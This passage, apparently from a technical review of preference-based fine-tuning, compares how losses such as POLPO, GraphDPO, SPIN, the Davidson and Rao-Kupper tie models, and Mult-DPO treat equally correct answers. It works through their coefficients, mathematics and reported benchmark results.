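| DPO, Pareto pairs | 39.73 ± 2.30 | 45.84 ± 2.12 | 66.27 ± 0.76 | 71.07 ± 1.01 |
| GraphDPO, Pareto | 41.27 ± 1.42 | 47.40 ± 1.03 | 65.87 ± 0.99 | 69.89 ± 1.61 |
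| POLPO, full success | 39.93 ± 1.70 | 45.24 ± 2.28 | 66.40 ± 0.69 | 70.73 ± 0.24 |
| POLPO, share | 42.00 ± 1.91 | 48.53 ± 1.84 | 67.40 ± 2.11 | 71.93 ± 2.03 |
| POLPO, Pareto | 44.73 ± 0.61 | 52.42 ± 1.00 | 67.93 ± 0.83 | 75.49 ± 0.56 |

With the smaller model, POLPO with Pareto comparisons had a solve rate 2.3 percentage points higher than the better version of GRPO, a gap several times the standard deviation. With the larger model, the lead was a less convincing 1.3 points, or about seven problems. The average share of tests passed rose by about four points, but roughly two thirds of that gain came from programs that were still only partly correct.

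Yamashita and colleagues conclude that the improvement requires both the Pareto comparisons and POLPO's likelihood. Their choice of learning rates weakens this conclusion. They trained both the full-success version of POLPO and a version of GRPO that used Pareto comparisons with GRPO's learning rate, which was 2.5 to 5 times lower than the one they used for the Pareto version of POLPO. Each test therefore changed the learning rate as well as the comparisons or the likelihood.

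Second, the Pareto order and the order by share were nearly always the same. With only three tests, at most about 8% of training groups for the smaller model and 3% for the larger one contained incomparable programs, and the two rules give identical comparisons in every other group. An advantage of almost four points in average tests passed is surprisingly large for a rule that so seldom changes the comparisons. The advantage appeared with both models, but with only three runs per version, it could still be due to chance.

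The two rules should differ more on APPS, whose problems have more tests. About 14% to 23% of groups on APPS and on AceCode, another set of programming problems, contained incomparable programs. Yamashita and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 2,398 introductory APPS problems. The model trained with POLPO passed every test on 25.9% of 1,000 test problems, compared with 23.6% for the better version of GRPO and 24.3% for REINFORCE++, a related method that standardises rewards over the whole batch. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the standard error from testing on 1,000 problems is about 1.4 points, so POLPO's lead could be partly luck.

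After training on AceCode, POLPO was best or tied for best on four benchmarks from other collections. The leads were small, and each result came from a single run. On the two benchmark versions with stricter tests, POLPO solved three more of 164 problems than the next-best method on one and five more of 378 on the other.

### Instructions with several requirements

Pareto comparisons also work when the checks are unrelated requirements, such as a word limit and a ban on commas. Yamashita and colleagues tested this on three datasets. IFM5 has up to five requirements per prompt, and MulDimIF has up to eight. MathIF combines a mathematics problem with one to three formatting or wording requirements, and a response succeeds only if it meets them all and its answer is right. The table shows the percentage of responses that passed every check. The MathIF figures come from single training runs of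 a model that writes out its reasoning before answering.

| Training | IFM5 | MulDimIF | MathIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1 | 57.3 | 6.2 |
| GRPO, full success | 56.4 ± 0.8 | 88.3 ± 0.2 | 22.6 |
| GRPO, share | 57.1 ± 1.7 | 89.1 ± 1.0 | 30.7 |
| DPO, Pareto pairs | 61.0 ± 0.6 | 89.0 ± 0.4 | 31.9 |
| GraphDPO, Pareto | 59.6 ± 2.2 | 89.7 ± 0.8 | 24.8 |
| POLPO, Pareto | 61.3 ± 0.2 | 90.1 ± 0.7 | 33.8 |

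POLPO had the highest average on all three datasets. On IFM5, it clearly beat GRPO, but ordinary DPO trained on the same Pareto comparisons did almost as well, so the joint likelihood seems to have added little there. On MulDimIF, the differences among the best methods were about as large as the spread between runs. On MathIF, POLPO's lead over DPO was eight responses out of 420.

Partial credit made many more groups usable. Before training, 47.7% of IFM5 groups contained a Pareto comparison, but only 17.7% contained both a full success and a failure. On MathIF, the figures were 75.2% and 26.4%. Ranking by share gave almost the same percentages as Pareto dominance, so the stricter rule excluded very few groups.

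Even so, on IFM5 about 42% of the groups with at least one failed check gave no comparison, nearly always because all 16 responses passed and failed the same checks. Adding a verified response as an anchor would provide a comparison in all of these groups, since it would dominate any response that fails a check. Partial credit therefore reduces the need for an anchor but does not remove it.

The MathIF results also show a drawback of treating all checks alike. A response with the right answer that breaks a formatting rule ranks neither above nor below one that follows the rule but gets the answer wrong. When the model did not write out its reasoning first, it answered 31.4% of the mathematics problems correctly after GRPO training on full success, compared with 26.9% after POLPO training. Slightly more of its responses still passed every check with POLPO, 21.4% against 20.2%, because it followed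 the other requirements much more often.

### GraphDPO with layers by pass rate

Liu and colleagues ranked APPS programs by the share of tests they passed. They divided each problem's tests into at most ten groups, so a program could fall into one of up to 11 levels. Programs at the same level form a layer and are not compared with each other, even if they pass different tests.

One example has eight programs: two pass every test, three pass 60% of the tests, and three pass none. At equal scores, GraphDPO's coefficients are +0.17 for each fully correct program, +0.09 for each one at 60%, and −0.21 for each one that passes none. The loss therefore pushes partly correct programs up about half as strongly as correct ones, even though the model has already written two correct solutions.

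On APPS, GraphDPO without an anchor passed 72.93% of tests on average, with a standard deviation of 0.72 over several runs. The next-best method, LiPO, reached 68.96% ± 0.51, and PRO, GRPO and ordinary DPO scored between 68.3% and 68.9%. GraphDPO's lead over LiPO without the anchor is therefore 3.97 points, several times the spread between runs. Liu and colleagues report a lead of 4.80 points, which is for the anchored version.

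They attribute the lead to the additional layers, and support this by grouping 400 test problems by the number of layers in the untrained model's answers:

| Layers | Gain over the untrained model | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +16.8 | 329 |
| 3 | +25.9 | 58 |
| 4 or more | +36.2 | 13 |

This is weak evidence for the explanation. The comparison is with the untrained model, so it does not show that GraphDPO's advantage over other training methods grows with the number of layers. The last row also contains only 13 problems.

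The first row also seems to be mislabeled. Liu and colleagues report that 47% of the 400 problems, about 188, had two or more layers, but the rows of the table add up to 400. The 329 problems in the first row are exactly those with fewer than three layers, so about 212 of them probably had only one. On some of these one-layer problems, the untrained model already passed every test in all eight attempts and had little room to improve, which would lower the row's average gain under any training method.

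### Why the two papers disagree about GraphDPO

In experiments by Liu and colleagues, GraphDPO without an anchor beat GRPO on APPS by 4.3 points. When Yamashita and colleagues ran it, it did slightly worse than GRPO on MBPP and solved 21.8% of APPS problems, compared with 23.3% and 23.6% for the two versions of GRPO. But it did better than both versions on IFM5 and MulDimIF. On MathIF, it beat GRPO trained on full success but was well behind GRPO trained on the share of checks passed.

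The MBPP gaps and GraphDPO's lead over the better version of GRPO on MulDimIF are within the spread between runs, so they don't need an explanation. The main conflict is the APPS gap, which amounts to 15 to 18 problems out of 1,000 in single runs.

The set-ups on APPS differed in several ways:

| | Liu and colleagues | Yamashita and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Order of programs | Share of tests passed | Pareto dominance |
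| β | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Model | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct |
| Training problems | 1,644, filtered | 2,398, introductory level |
| Longest response | 7,000 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
| Training length | Until convergence | Two passes through the data |

The missing anchor does not explain the conflict, because GraphDPO beat GRPO without one in the original experiments. The choice of measure does not explain it either, because GraphDPO also trailed GRPO in the rerun on the measure Liu and colleagues used, the average share of tests passed (37.4% against 39.0%). The learning rate is also an unlikely cause. Yamashita and colleagues chose it separately for each method, but on APPS they chose the same value for GraphDPO and GRPO, and it matched the peak learning rate in the original experiments.

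The difference in β is large enough to change how the loss behaves. If an answer becomes 17,000 times as probable, its score rises by about 4.9 with β = 0.5 but by only 0.01 with β = 0.001. At the smaller value, the coefficients hardly change from their starting values, so GraphDPO keeps training just as strongly on comparisons that the model already gets right. But a small β cannot be the whole explanation, because POLPO did well with the same value in the rerun, and GraphDPO beat GRPO on MATH with β = 0.002.

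The change to Pareto comparisons affects only the groups with incomparable programs, which are a minority even on APPS. The model and the response limit may matter more. In the original experiments, the average share of tests passed rose from 44% to 73%. In the rerun, no method raised it by more than seven percentage points, so the methods had less room to differ.

The contrast between coding and instruction following may have more to do with GRPO than with GraphDPO. DPO on Pareto pairs showed much the same pattern, scoring lower than GRPO on MBPP and APPS and higher on IFM5. In the IFM5 and MulDimIF experiments, GRPO had a penalty for moving away from the initial model, and each group had 16 responses. In the coding experiments, GRPO had no such penalty, and each group had eight responses. All methods also used the same learning rate.

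Neither paper changed these settings one at a time, so their results cannot show which setting reversed the ranking on APPS. Repeating the rerun with layers based on pass rate would isolate the effect of the Pareto order, and trying a few values of β would show whether 0.001 put GraphDPO at a disadvantage. Both tests would need several runs per method because the gap is under two percentage points.

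## What happens when equally correct answers are given an order

In case two, A and B both reach the right answer of 72. The verifier's results rank each of them above C and D, which gives four comparisons. The other two pairs, A with B and C with D, are ties. A loss that requires a single winner or a complete order must break at least one tie, and how it does so affects what the model learns.

### A correct answer among the losers

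The top-choice loss ranks A above the other three answers. When all four answers have equal scores, it gives A a coefficient of +0.75 and B, C and D −0.25 each, so it pushes the correct answer B down as much as the wrong answers C and D. Comparing A with each answer separately also pushes B, C and D down equally, with a coefficient of −0.5 each.

When Hong and colleagues derive this loss, they describe the responses below the preferred one as unranked alternatives. These responses have no order among themselves, but each still ranks below the preferred response, so the loss pushes each one down. That suited their data, because they had generated the other responses to violate the instruction. But a list of the model's own samples may contain many correct answers. If six of the eight candidates ranked below an anchor are correct, three quarters of the downward push falls on correct answers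 when the scores are equal.

The imbalance can grow during training. If B has become more probable and scores 2, while the other three answers score 0, B's coefficient is −0.71 and those of C and D are about −0.10. The loss treats B as the hardest negative because the model has learned to write it more often.

### A fixed order

A full ranking of A, B, C, D gives B a coefficient of +0.42 at equal scores, so training at first raises the scores of both correct answers. The problem appears later, and the table compares equal scores with a point at which both correct answers score 5 and both wrong ones score 0.

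| Scores of A, B, C, D | Loss | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | Top choice | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | Full ranking | +0.75 | +0.42 | −0.08 | −1.08 |
| 5, 5, 0, 0 | Top choice | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 5, 5, 0, 0 | Full ranking | +0.50 | −0.48 | +0.49 | −0.51 |

When correct answers A and B each score 5 and wrong answers C and D each score 0, each correct answer already ranks above each wrong one with a probability of 99.3%. The model has learned nearly everything that the verifier's results support, but the full-ranking loss still pushes each answer's score by about 0.5, almost entirely to separate A from B and C from D.

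With $d = s_A - s_B$, the comparison that ranks A above B pushes $s_A$ up by $1 - \sigma(d)$. This is positive for every $d$, so the comparison always acts to widen the gap, even after one has opened.

Ranking one wrong answer above the other causes a distortion from the first step, because the verifier rates D's answer of 96 no worse than C's answer of 24. At equal scores, D gets −1.08 and C gets −0.08, and swapping their places would swap the numbers. The difference is exactly 1, the amount that C gains from being the third pick.

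When eight answers have equal scores, the full-ranking loss pushes the first five up and the last three down. If six are correct, the correct answer in sixth place gets a push of −0.22. If only three are correct, the wrong answers in fourth and fifth place get +0.37 and +0.12. If all eight are correct, the last one gets −1.72, even though the verifier gives no basis for ranking any of them above another. Such prompts become more common as the model improves, so a growing share of the training signal is arbitrary. Liu and colleagues expect the most damage on hard problems, where correct solutions can differ widely.

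### An order drawn at random

Suppose that the training program instead draws the order of A and B at random each time it uses them. Half the time it trains on A above B, and half the time on B above A. The average log-likelihood of this comparison is

$$\tfrac12 \log \sigma(d) + \tfrac12 \log \sigma(-d)$$

and its derivative with respect to $d$ is

$$\tfrac12\bigl(1-\sigma(d)\bigr) - \tfrac12\,\sigma(d) = \tfrac12 - \sigma(d)$$

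If A has the higher score, $\sigma(d)$ exceeds 1/2, so the comparison pushes A down by $\sigma(d) - \tfrac12$ on average and pushes B up by the same amount. When $d = 2$, the average push is 0.38. A random order therefore pulls the two scores together. When the scores are equal, the average push is zero, but each draw still pushes one answer up and the other down by 0.5, which adds noise to training.

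Methods that sample new answers for every update may never use the same pair twice, so they cannot redraw its order. The result is much the same as redrawing it if the order is unrelated to the answers' content. Over many prompts, no feature of an answer then predicts whether it ranks first, and the effects of the arbitrary rankings tend to cancel.

A loss can also pull tied scores together without any random draw. Nagpal (2025), in *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities*, shows that the Plackett-Luce model has the same form as the Cox model, which statisticians use to study the time until an event such as a machine failure. In the Cox formula, tied items remain in each other's denominators. In case two, the denominators for A and B each include all four answers, and those for C and D include only C and D. At equal scores, the coefficients are +0.5 for both A and B and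 −0.5 for both C and D, so tied answers are treated equally. Once A and B are far above C and D, A's coefficient is close to $1 - 2\sigma(d)$, twice the average push from a random order.

Unlike all of these treatments, leaving the pair out of the loss does not directly push on the gap between A and B. Yamashita and colleagues state that an unordered pair does not require equal scores. The gap can still change, because the loss compares both answers with C and D and all the answers share the model's parameters.

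### What a tie-breaking rule teaches

A program can also break ties by a second criterion, such as length or a reward model's score. The order is then consistent across prompts, so the model can learn the criterion. If the shorter of two correct answers always ranks higher, training favours short answers. At equal scores, the pairwise push is 0.5 whether the lower-ranked answer is wrong or just longer.

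A developer may want shorter answers because they cost less to generate. But among wrong answers, ranking shorter ones first can reward a flaw. C is short because it omits the last step, so this rule would favour it over D for leaving the problem unfinished.

A good reward model could add useful information by ranking a sound solution above one that reached the right number by luck. But if the reward model gives higher scores for a confident tone or a familiar layout, the model in training learns to produce those instead. Ordering correct answers adds a second judgement about quality, and it makes sense only if that judgement is reliable enough to train on.

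Always ranking the reference solution first also breaks ties between correct answers, so it teaches the model to write like the dataset, even on problems it already solves correctly in another way.

### SPIN

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) builds a method called SPIN on this rule. The current model writes a response to each prompt in a dataset. SPIN always labels the dataset's response the winner and the model's response the loser, without checking whether the model's response is correct. It then trains on these pairs with the DPO loss, using the model that wrote the losing responses as the reference model. The trained model writes the losing responses for the next round.

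In case two, SPIN would pair A with B and push B down. Chen, Deng and colleagues prove that training has nothing left to improve when the model's distribution of responses matches the dataset's. At that point, every pair is equally likely to appear in either order, so the average push is zero. A model that solves every problem in its own style has not reached this point, because its distribution still differs from the dataset's.

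Their formula for an ideal round of training shows what happens to such a model:

$$p_{t+1}(y) \propto p_t(y)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y)}{p_t(y)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

Here $p_t$ is the model before the round, $p_{\text{data}}$ is the dataset's distribution, and $\lambda$ corresponds to $\beta$. Suppose the model writes A and B half the time each, while the dataset contains 90% A-type solutions and 10% B-type solutions. With $\lambda = 1$, one round moves the model to 90% A and 10% B. With $\lambda = 2$, it moves to 75% and 25%. Accuracy is 100% before and after. If the dataset contains only A, the formula gives B a probability of zero.

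SPIN nevertheless worked well on the model Chen, Deng and colleagues designed the experiment for, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. They used 50,000 prompts from the general conversations it had already been trained on. Over several rounds, its average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 63.2, and its GSM8K accuracy rose by more than ten points. Further ordinary training on the dataset's responses raised the average by no more than one point, so comparing those responses with the model's own seems to have helped.

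The rule probably did little harm there because the dataset's responses were usually better. Chen, Deng and colleagues report a persistent quality gap between the two sources, and they acknowledge that imitating a fixed dataset limits what the model can achieve. The gains fell from 2.66 points in the first round to 1.32 in the second and approached zero by the last.

A mathematics model that already solves most of its training problems is different, because the original SPIN would reject many correct samples. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, SPIN beat ordinary DPO by about one point on GSM8K but trailed it by about three on both MATH-500 and APPS. Rejecting correct samples could explain the poorer results, but Liu and colleagues describe SPIN as ranking its samples, which the original does not do. Their version may therefore have used the verifier, so we can't tell from these results whether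 rejecting correct samples does harm.

### Models with a tie as a third outcome

Statisticians have long had models of paired comparisons in which a tie is a possible result. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, put two of them in place of the Bradley-Terry model in DPO. Rao and Kupper proposed the first in 1967. They assumed that a judge notices a difference only if it exceeds a threshold $\alpha$, which gives

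$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(d - \alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = (e^{2\alpha} - 1)\,\sigma(d-\alpha)\,\sigma(-d-\alpha)$$

Davidson's model, from 1970, makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two probabilities of winning. With $w$ for an answer's exponentiated score,

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{w_A}{w_A + w_B + 2\nu\sqrt{w_A w_B}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu\sqrt{w_A w_B}}{w_A + w_B + 2\nu\sqrt{w_A w_B}}$$

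In both models, a tie is most likely when the scores are equal. Chen, Yang and colleagues set $\alpha = \log 3$ and $\nu = 1$, so that two answers with equal scores tie half the time. With $\nu = 1$, Davidson's model amounts to comparing the answers twice, each time with half the score gap, and declaring a tie if each wins once.

Training on a pair labelled as a tie raises the tie probability, which brings the scores together. The table shows the average push on A when it leads B by $d$, and B gets the opposite push.

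| Treatment of the pair | d = 0 | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A always above B | +0.50 | +0.27 | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Random order | 0 | −0.23 | −0.38 | −0.49 |
| Rao-Kupper tie | 0 | −0.37 | −0.67 | −0.98 |
| Davidson tie | 0 | −0.12 | −0.23 | −0.42 |
| Left out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A tie label therefore has the same kind of effect as a random order, but without the noise from individual draws.

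Chen, Yang and colleagues tested the models on translation and summarization. For translation, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 32 versions of each sentence, and BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality, graded them. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest grades formed a tied pair. For summaries of Reddit posts, the tied pairs were those whose two summaries received the most similar scores from a model trained with DPO. Plain DPO can't represent a tie, so its training data marked one response in each tied pair as the winner.

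The table gives the best result of each method, with the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference model in brackets. If several settings tied, it shows the lowest divergence. It omits one setting of plain DPO that produced translations three times as long as the reference translations.

| Training | Chinese to English, BLEURT | French to English, BLEURT | Summaries preferred to human ones |
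|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.6 | 74.8 | 37.5% |
| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 (29.0) | 76.5 (10.7) | 71.5% (57.1) |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 66.6 (18.2) | 76.4 (8.5) | 69.5% (70.7) |
| Rao-Kupper, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 (11.7) | 76.6 (13.3) | 68.0% (12.5) |
| Davidson, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 (13.3) | 76.6 (10.3) | 71.5% (54.1) |

Adding tied pairs to plain DPO lowered its best result on all three tasks, though only slightly on French. With the tied pairs included, both tie models matched plain DPO trained only on clear pairs in the Chinese test and beat it by 0.1 points in the French test. On summaries, the Davidson version matched DPO on clear pairs at 71.5%, but the Rao-Kupper version reached only 68.0%, less than plain DPO with the tied pairs. The tie models' main advantage was that they often reached similar quality while staying closer to the reference model.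 On summaries, for example, the Rao-Kupper version won 68.0% of comparisons at a divergence of 12.5, while plain DPO on clear pairs won 63.7% at a divergence of 10.0. That gap is 11 summaries in a test of only 256.

Another test on summaries reversed the order of every tied pair. With $\beta = 0.3$, plain DPO won 58.6% of comparisons with the original order and 60.9% with the reversed one, a difference of six summaries. The choice of winner in a tied pair mattered little, but naming a winner at all seems to have been harmful, since plain DPO won 63.7% without the tied pairs. At the same $\beta$, the Rao-Kupper and Davidson versions won 68.0% and 68.8%.

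These gains may not come from the tie labels alone, because the new models also change the loss on clear pairs. At equal scores, the Rao-Kupper model pushes the winner of a clear pair up by 0.75, compared with 0.5 under plain DPO. Training the new models on clear pairs only would separate the two effects, but Chen, Yang and colleagues report no such run. They also had no human-labelled ties. The two translations in a tied pair had nearly equal grades but could both be poor, whereas A and B both pass a check and may use quite different methods.

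### Whether equally correct answers should score the same

The translation experiment also shows how a model scores tied answers when its training leaves them out. On new tied pairs, the score gap had a standard deviation of 13.2 after plain DPO on clear pairs with $\beta = 0.1$, compared with 1.3 for the Rao-Kupper version and 2.0 for the Davidson version. A gap of 13 means the model ranks one translation above the other with near certainty, though their grades are almost the same. Whether this is a fault depends on whether tied answers should have equal scores.

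The score measures how far an answer's probability has moved from the reference model, so equal scores do not mean equal probabilities. If $s_A = s_B$, then

$$\frac{p(A)}{p(B)} = \frac{q(A)}{q(B)}$$

A loss that pulls the scores of solutions A and B together preserves the reference model's preference between them. If the reference model writes B a thousand times as often as A, so does the trained model.

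In the reward-maximisation problem behind DPO, an answer's score at the optimum is its reward minus a constant that depends only on the prompt. If the reward is 1 for every correct answer and 0 for every wrong one, two correct answers to the same prompt should end with the same score. The best model then raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, which keeps the variety of correct answers that the reference model had.

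But this conclusion depends on the reward and on the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and correctness alone determines neither. A model that writes A 50% of the time and B 40% is right as often as one that writes A 10% and B 80%. If one solution has sounder reasoning, it should arguably get a higher reward, even though the verifier passes both.

Equal scores can also prevent the model from learning an unusual reference solution. Suppose the reference model writes B with probability 0.01 and A with probability $10^{-20}$. B can become at most 100 times as probable, because no probability exceeds 1. If A must have the same score, the same limit applies to it, so its probability can reach at most $10^{-18}$. A loss that omits the pair lets A's probability rise much further.

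When the verifier gives partial credit, treating every unordered pair as a tie can contradict the test results. Yamashita and colleagues point this out using an example of three programs, where B ranks above D and C has no order relative to either. If C had to score the same as both B and D, then B and D would have to score the same.

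## Losses that put all correct answers first without ordering them

In case two, A and B are correct and C and D are wrong. A loss can use the four comparisons between a correct and a wrong answer and leave out the two ties, A with B and C with D. Adding up four DPO losses would do this, but three other losses treat the correct answers as one group and the wrong answers as another. None of the three ranks A against B, but they all push A and B differently when their scores differ.

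As in the POLPO formulas, $w$ is an answer's exponentiated score. Let $N = w_C + w_D$ be the total for the wrong answers and $W = w_A + w_B + N$ the total for the whole list.

### Three ways to combine the comparisons

The separate-contrast loss compares each correct answer with all the wrong ones and averages the results:

$$L_{\text{separate}} = -\frac12\left(\log\frac{w_A}{w_A+N} + \log\frac{w_B}{w_B+N}\right)$$

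This is GraphDPO's loss when the verifier only returns pass or fail. Each answer is compared with its dominated set, so A and B do not appear in each other's denominators. Liu and colleagues call this masking. C and D have empty dominated sets, so they have no terms of their own and appear only in the denominators for A and B.

Zhang and Stratos (2026), in *ReNCE*, derived the same average from noise contrastive estimation, an older technique that trains a model to pick the right label from a set that includes sampled wrong ones. They changed the score in two ways. Their reference model is the one that generated the current batch of samples, so it changes with every batch. They also add a margin to the scores of wrong answers. A correct answer in the required format gets a reward of 1, a wrong answer in that format gets 0.1, and anything else gets 0. The margin is half the difference between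 the wrong answer's reward and the best reward in the group, which is 0.45 for a wrong answer in the required format when the best reward is 1. If all four answers in case two are in that format and have equal scores before the margin is added, the margin raises the push on each correct answer from 0.33 to 0.38.

The summed-weight loss puts the correct answers' total inside one logarithm:

$$L_{\text{summed}} = -\log\frac{w_A+w_B}{W}$$

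The fraction is the Plackett-Luce probability that the first pick is any one of the correct answers. Multi-Preference Optimization (MPO), a 2024 extension of DPO, may have this form. Liu and colleagues describe it as a contrast between a set of preferred responses and a set of dispreferred ones, which fits the summed-weight loss but also some other losses.

The all-orders loss adds up the probabilities of every ranking that puts both correct answers above both wrong ones:

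$$L_{\text{all}} = -\log\left(\frac{w_A}{W}\cdot\frac{w_B}{w_B+N} + \frac{w_B}{W}\cdot\frac{w_A}{w_A+N}\right)$$

The first product covers the rankings that begin with A, then B, and the second covers those that begin with B, then A. The order of C and D does not affect the result, as in the top-choice loss. *Learning-to-Rank with Partitioned Preference* (Ma, Yi and colleagues, 2021) studied this likelihood for any number of ordered groups. POLPO's loss reduces to this likelihood when there is a single pass-or-fail check.

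### Which correct answer gets the larger push

The table gives the score coefficients of the three losses when all scores are equal, when A is slightly ahead, and when A is far ahead.

| Scores of A, B, C, D | Loss | A | B | C and D, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | Separate contrasts | +0.33 | +0.33 | −0.33 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | Summed weight | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | All orders | +0.58 | +0.58 | −0.58 |
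| 1, 0, 0, 0 | Separate contrasts | +0.21 | +0.33 | −0.27 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | Summed weight | +0.26 | +0.09 | −0.17 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | All orders | +0.30 | +0.62 | −0.46 |
| 5, 0, 0, 0 | Separate contrasts | +0.01 | +0.33 | −0.17 |
| 5, 0, 0, 0 | Summed weight | +0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| 5, 0, 0, 0 | All orders | 0.00 | +0.67 | −0.33 |

When correct answer A scores slightly higher than correct answer B, the summed-weight loss pushes up A's score almost three times as hard as B's. Its total upward push is $N/W$, the probability that the first pick is wrong, split between A and B in proportion to their exponentiated scores. The other two losses push B up harder because B is more likely than A to rank below a wrong answer.

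The last three rows show which scores bring each loss close to zero. When A scores 5 and the others score 0, the first pick is correct with probability 98.7%, so the summed-weight loss is nearly zero even though B, which is also correct, scores the same as the wrong answers. The separate-contrast and all-orders losses approach zero only when every correct answer scores far above every wrong one, so training with them keeps raising B's score.

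### Variety among correct solutions

The likely effect on variety is inferred from these coefficients and not from experiments. Suppose A and B represent two methods of reaching the right answer. Under the summed-weight loss, the method whose probability has risen more since the reference model gets the larger push, so the gap between the two widens and training could settle on a single method. Under the other two losses, the method whose probability has risen less gets the larger push, so the gap narrows. Once both methods are well above the wrong answers, the pushes fade and any remaining gap stays.

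A small $\beta$ weakens this effect, as it does for wrong answers under the top-choice loss. At $\beta = 0.002$, the value Liu and colleagues used for MATH, all three losses would push the two correct answers almost equally.

None of the three losses controls how often the model samples each method. If the model uses A's method nine times as often as B's, A's method is reinforced about nine times as often, even if the loss treats the correct answers in each list equally. A loss that leaves correct answers unordered can therefore still reduce the variety of methods the model uses.

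### Which problems get the most weight

When $\beta$ is small, the scores stay close together and the coefficients stay near their equal-score values. The three losses then divide their pushes the same way within a list, but they weight problems differently. The table shows the total upward push on the correct answers for a problem with eight candidates and equal scores.

| Loss | 1 correct | 4 correct | 7 correct |
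|---|---|---|---|
| Separate contrasts | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Summed weight | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| All orders | 0.88 | 2.54 | 1.72 |

With one correct answer, all three losses are the same as the top-choice loss. As the model solves a problem more often, the summed-weight loss soon gives that problem little weight, because the first pick is probably correct already. The all-orders loss gives more weight to problems with several correct answers, because each correct answer has to outrank every wrong one. Switching losses therefore also changes which problems dominate training, and a difference in accuracy between the losses might come from this change.

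### The cost of summing over all orders

The separate-contrast and summed-weight losses need one exponential per answer and one total for the wrong answers, so their computation grows in proportion to K. Liu and colleagues used simpler code that takes time proportional to K² in all their experiments, because that time was still negligible compared with running the language model.

The all-orders sum has one term for every order of the correct answers. Seven correct answers have 5,040 orders, and 15 have about 1.3 trillion. Zhu, Steck and colleagues (2026), in *Mult-DPO*, point out an equivalent formula with fewer terms. For two correct answers, it is

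$$P = 1 - \frac{N}{w_A+N} - \frac{N}{w_B+N} + \frac{N}{w_A+w_B+N}$$

For two correct answers, A and B, the probability that both rank above every wrong answer is 1, minus the probability that some wrong answer ranks above A, minus the same probability for B, plus the probability that some wrong answer ranks above both. For $c$ correct answers there are $2^c$ terms, which is 128 for seven and 32,768 for 15. The number of terms still grows exponentially, but like POLPO's exact calculation, this one is manageable for lists of eight or 16.

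Much larger groups need another method. Ma and colleagues worked on tasks such as tagging a document with labels from a very large set, where the group of relevant labels can be big. They used the fact that the Plackett-Luce model is equivalent to adding random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each score and then sorting. Suppose that the noisy score of the best wrong answer is known, and call its percentile $u$. Whether A beats that score is then independent of whether B does, so the two probabilities multiply. Averaging over $u$ gives

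$$P = \int_0^1 \left(1 - u^{w_A/N}\right)\left(1 - u^{w_B/N}\right) du$$

A computer can approximate this integral by dividing the range of $u$ into small intervals. For a fixed accuracy, the computation time grows roughly with the cube of the group's size, so only the exact sum takes exponential time.

The integral also shows that the all-orders loss never pushes a correct answer down. Raising $w_A$ increases the first factor at every value of $u$ and leaves the second unchanged, so it always increases $P$.

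### Mult-DPO's cheaper bound

Zhu and colleagues replace the exact probability with a simpler one. For two correct answers, it is

$$P_{\text{Mult}} = 2\cdot\frac{w_A}{W}\cdot\frac{w_B}{W}$$

This is the probability of drawing A once and B once in two independent draws from the whole list. A ranking instead removes the first answer before the second pick, which makes the other correct answer more likely to be picked next. $P_{\text{Mult}}$ is therefore never larger than the exact probability, and its negative logarithm is never smaller than the all-orders loss. Ma and colleagues had already tested the same bound as a baseline, and they credit the bound to a 2010 paper. In their simulations, the integral recovered the true scores better than the bound.

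Unlike the exact loss, the bound can push a correct answer's score down. A's coefficient is $1 - 2w_A/W$, which is negative whenever A has more than half of the list's total weight. When A scores 5, B scores 3 and the two wrong answers score 0, both correct answers are already well above the wrong ones, but Mult-DPO still pushes A down by 0.74 and B up by 0.76. The Cox formula treats tied answers in the same way. With $c$ correct answers, Mult-DPO pushes down any of them whose share of the weight exceeds $1/c$. It leaves the correct answers unordered in that it does not favour one over another, but it still pulls their scores together.

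Zhu and colleagues also prove a limit on the gap between the bound and the exact loss. For two correct answers, the gap is at most $\log(1 + (w_A+w_B)/N)$. This limit grows as the correct answers' scores rise further above the incorrect ones, and the gap can grow too. At scores of 5, 5, 0 and 0, the exact probability is 0.98, while $P_{\text{Mult}}$ is 0.49.

The Mult-DPO paper tests the method only on recommendation, where a user may like several of the listed items. The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter model, measured by DCG over the top five items divided by its maximum possible value. The standard errors are between 0.0020 and 0.0035.

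| Training | Goodreads (books) | MovieLens (films) | Reddit (conversations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top choice, one liked item | 0.118 | 0.063 | 0.104 |
| DPO loss summed over all pairs | 0.125 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| Mult-DPO | 0.129 | 0.075 | 0.137 |

Mult-DPO did best on all three datasets and had its clearest lead on Reddit, where the lists contain the most liked items. Summing the DPO loss over all pairs of liked and other items also leaves the liked items unordered, so that lead must come from how the losses combine the comparisons. The measure is higher when all the liked items rank near the top, which suits a loss that raises the liked item furthest behind. A mathematics problem needs only one correct answer, so the advantage might not carry over to mathematics.

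Zhu and colleagues could compute the exact loss only on examples with at most three liked items. The bound held throughout training on those examples, but too few examples remained for a useful comparison of test accuracy. They also extended Mult-DPO to several quality levels by applying the bound at each boundary between levels. Using four levels of film ratings instead of two raised a smaller model's MovieLens score from 0.065 to 0.073.

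### Where GraphDPO's loss stops being a ranking probability

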